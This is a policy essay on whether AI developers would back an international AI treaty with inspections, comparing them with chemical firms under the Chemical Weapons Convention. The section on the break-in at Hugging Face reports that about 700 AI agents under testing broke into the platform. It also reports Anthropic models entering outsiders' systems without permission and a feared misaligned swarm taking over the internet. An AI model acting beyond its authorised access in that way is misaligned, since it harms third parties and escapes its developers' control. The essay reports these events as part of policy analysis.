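Unlike the chemical manufacturers, AI developers sell the product that most of the proposed treaties would limit. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines the document Anthropic published before selling shares to the public and finds that the company's core plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it, and has committed to about $800 billion of computing. Mowshowitz is a critic of the company, but a commitment that large is hard to reconcile with a long halt in development.

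The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would let Anthropic keep selling its current models but bar it from training larger ones. Amodei rejects this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He would slow it down instead, and thinks going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

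A treaty that banned only certain uses would burden AI companies much less. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thinks the easiest international agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons or letting customers make them. He ranks an agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, as harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI as harder still.

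For the first of these, AI companies are almost in the chemical firms' position. They earn nothing from biological weapons, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised for specialists to stop their models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. But existing treaties already ban the weapons. A new treaty could add a duty on developers to prevent misuse, and enforcing it would require testing their models. A ban on uses is therefore easy for the companies to accept mainly as long as nobody checks compliance.

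Cyberattacks are a harder case. In 1990 the chemical companies Occidental and Mobay refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas. But in June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cited a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, for offensive cyber operations. If the report is right, Anthropic has a stake in work that a treaty on AI cyberattacks might forbid.

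### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found that about 700 agents took part. Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

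The Hugging Face break-in did far less harm than the gas leak at Bhopal, but its effect on the rest of the industry is closer to Bhopal's. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got into outsiders' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident. Amodei urged every leading developer to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it.

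OpenAI's reputation has suffered more. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the break-in foreseeable.

The companies responded quickly, but with voluntary measures. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the access an employee has, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same. Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI could still raise money privately, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

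Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale and warned buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The filing's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Such warnings also protect a company from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so they are weak evidence that it would accept inspectors.

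In November Anthropic took steps that required more sacrifice. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, an issue of an industry newsletter, that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which suggests that investors did not panic, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

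The chemical companies could repair their image by giving up a sideline that earned them little, but what worries people about AI companies is their main product. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Many people who want a slowdown are worried about jobs, inequality or the electricity that data centres use, and a treaty against dangerous models would address none of these. Accepting inspectors might therefore improve an AI company's reputation less than leaving weapons work improved a chemical company's.

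Pressure from employees may matter more. Dow faced student protests against its recruiters in the 1960s, but AI companies face complaints from their own employees. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading developers asked the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading companies have only roughly 5,000 researchers. Many of the signatories may do other jobs, but companies that compete fiercely for staff cannot easily ignore them.

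### Writing the rules first

The American chemical association made its formal commitment when governments were already negotiating a treaty. Governments are not yet holding comparable talks on AI, so AI companies have more reason to shape domestic rules than international ones.

The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason magazine, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause development of advanced AI. It has not become law. California and the European Union already require leading developers to publish how they manage risks, and New York will do so in 2027.

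Amodei's alternative is a law with five parts:

- an assessment of the risks whenever a company begins to train a leading model or use it internally;
- tests by the government or licensed testers, who could block both a release and further training;
- evaluators working inside the companies;
- a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve the next one;
- limits on capability that a company may pass only if its safety measures have kept up.

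In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm even if they have complied with the law. A company that only wanted to escape stricter rules would probably ask Congress to override state laws. This suggests he wants more than a lenient law, though he speaks for only one company.

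The White House has given the others an easier option. On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. It creates no legal duties, though it says laws might eventually make sense. Most companies can wait to offer more while their own government asks for so little.

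Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker an international AI agreement, and has presented the country as neutral, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that under his proposed "Manchester Compact", people would be able to intervene, developers would disclose incidents and outsiders would check that models are safe. The prime minister's office adds beneficial use as a fourth aim.

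Burnham made his case to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. A day earlier, the government's AI Security Institute had warned him in a letter that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

The Manchester Compact is more like the 1989 Canberra conference than the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would commit its members to principles, and companies could endorse it without giving up much. The Canberra conference was still useful because it led to a permanent forum in which chemical firms advised the negotiators. The compact could do the same for AI if it produced a working group on, for example, how to carry out the independent checks.

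It may not get that far. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from the technology companies and a tight schedule among the obstacles. Britain also intends to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That leaves ministers with no stricter domestic law to threaten the companies with.

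If serious talks begin, AI companies will probably have more influence than the chemical associations had. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that the leading laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. Diplomats needed chemical firms to explain how factories worked, but the basic chemistry was in textbooks. Much of what they would need to know about the newest AI models is known only inside the companies.

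### Rivals at home and in China

The chemical industry's wish for equal burdens is the motive that AI companies share most fully. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Sofi 2026, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*).

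Anthropic's new waiting period is a rough measure of how much this matters. The company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He would therefore accept a wait four to six times as long if his rivals had to wait too.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that reaching a critical level of ability might take six more generations of models. Anthropic's own waits would then total 84 days, and the legal ones 12 to 18 months.

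An American law would not bind Chinese developers, who are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If each wait under such a law set American companies back by its full length, two or three waits would use up a six-month lead. The real loss would be smaller, because other work continues during the wait. Placing equal burdens on American and Chinese developers will eventually require an agreement with China.

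A few signs suggest that a treaty is possible. The US and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that cooperation among democracies is too narrow for risks on this scale, and calls for the UN to begin work on verification.

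The comparison with chemicals is weakest on market access. A country could escape the chemical treaty's trade limits by joining. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping American controls on chip exports, so China would bear the burdens of an agreement and still not get the chips. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose is closer to the chemical model because it would normally allow chip sales between members.

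That difference could divide the industry. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the September calls for a slowdown, though he later signed the accord. A cap on training would probably reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, but a treaty that reopened the Chinese market might offset some of the loss. Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips, has less to gain from such a treaty and fears the competition it might create.

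AI companies also have two reasons to want a treaty that chemical companies did not have to the same degree. One is that rivals that agree to slow down may break competition law, and a government-imposed limit would remove that problem. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before it works on safety, but Amodei thinks that some kinds of coordination will need government support.

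The second reason is that the American government can already close foreign markets without warning. In June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. A treaty with fixed rules on who may use which models might be better for business than such orders.

### Oversight and inspection

Several companies have accepted outside checks, but the checks differ in who carries them out and whether the company can refuse them.

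| Kind of check | Support from companies | Legal force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls and audits under the White House accord | Six signatories | None | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Evaluators with an employee's access | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI has promised | None so far | Independent groups such as METR |
| Tests that can block a model | Amodei proposes them; Altman welcomes federal safety standards in general | Binding, if Congress passes a law | The government or licensed testers |
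| Tests agreed with China | Amodei supports them but expects difficulty | Depends on the agreement | Possibly a global standards body |
| Treaty inspectors in data centres | Apparently no public endorsement by a leading developer | Binding | An international body |

In one respect, embedded evaluators would see more than OPCW inspectors do. An OPCW team stays at a thiodiglycol plant for up to four days, while an evaluator has an office and a company laptop and can follow a model's training from the start. But the company has invited the evaluator and can end the arrangement. A treaty would oblige it to admit people chosen by an international body, possibly including citizens of a rival state.

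Sofi points out that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its tests of whether a model could help with chemical weapons. The OPCW has no direct authority over chemical firms either, and reaches them through each member's national laws. AI companies could support a similar American law now, and Amodei's proposed tests would be a step towards one, but inspections by foreign inspectors would still require a treaty.

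### Why the companies might support a treaty

Every leading AI developer says it would move more carefully if the others did. Without a binding agreement that includes inspections, a company that slows down has only its competitors' word that they are doing the same. The companies would then want inspections out of self-interest, as the chemical associations did in 1991, when they asked for more plants to be inspected so that their rivals would share the burden.

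A limit might also be good for the largest companies' profits. They would spend less on training, new competitors would find it harder to catch up, and compliance would cost them little compared with their income. Steve Forbes suspected the big chemical firms of similar motives in 1997. But the advantage would shrink if customers could switch to good models that other developers had already released for free.

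Another accident could persuade AI companies to back a treaty. If a swarm of agents did serious damage, the companies might have to choose between a treaty they had helped write and a ban modeled on the Sanders bill.

### Why they might resist one

The chemical industry was mature, and the treaty did not limit its growth. Investors value AI companies for what their future models might earn, so even a limit that applied equally to all of them could destroy much of that value. Such a limit would also make it harder for the companies to pay for computing they have already ordered.

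Inspections could also expose AI companies' trade secrets. An inspector can check the thiodiglycol at an ink factory without learning the ink recipe, but one who has to approve a training run may need to see the code and data, which are themselves trade secrets. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, that inspector could be Chinese. Dixie Chemical, which had the same worry about its own methods, is the firm in the chemical debate that most resembles an AI developer.

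AI companies that disliked a treaty would hardly need to oppose it in public. They could praise oversight, as nearly all AI companies now do, and let the White House refuse anything binding. If talks began anyway, they could lobby over definitions and exemptions, as the Office of Technology Assessment expected chemical producers to do with the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention.

AI companies have more reason to resist a treaty that caps training, because it threatens both their growth and their secrets. A treaty that required tests before release would threaten both much less, and companies that already admit evaluators might well support it if China took part. In the 1980s, chemical companies let governments hold trial inspections in working plants before any treaty required it. An AI company unsure whether it could tolerate inspections could hold a similar trial by inviting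 officials from several countries to check one declared training run at one of its data centres.
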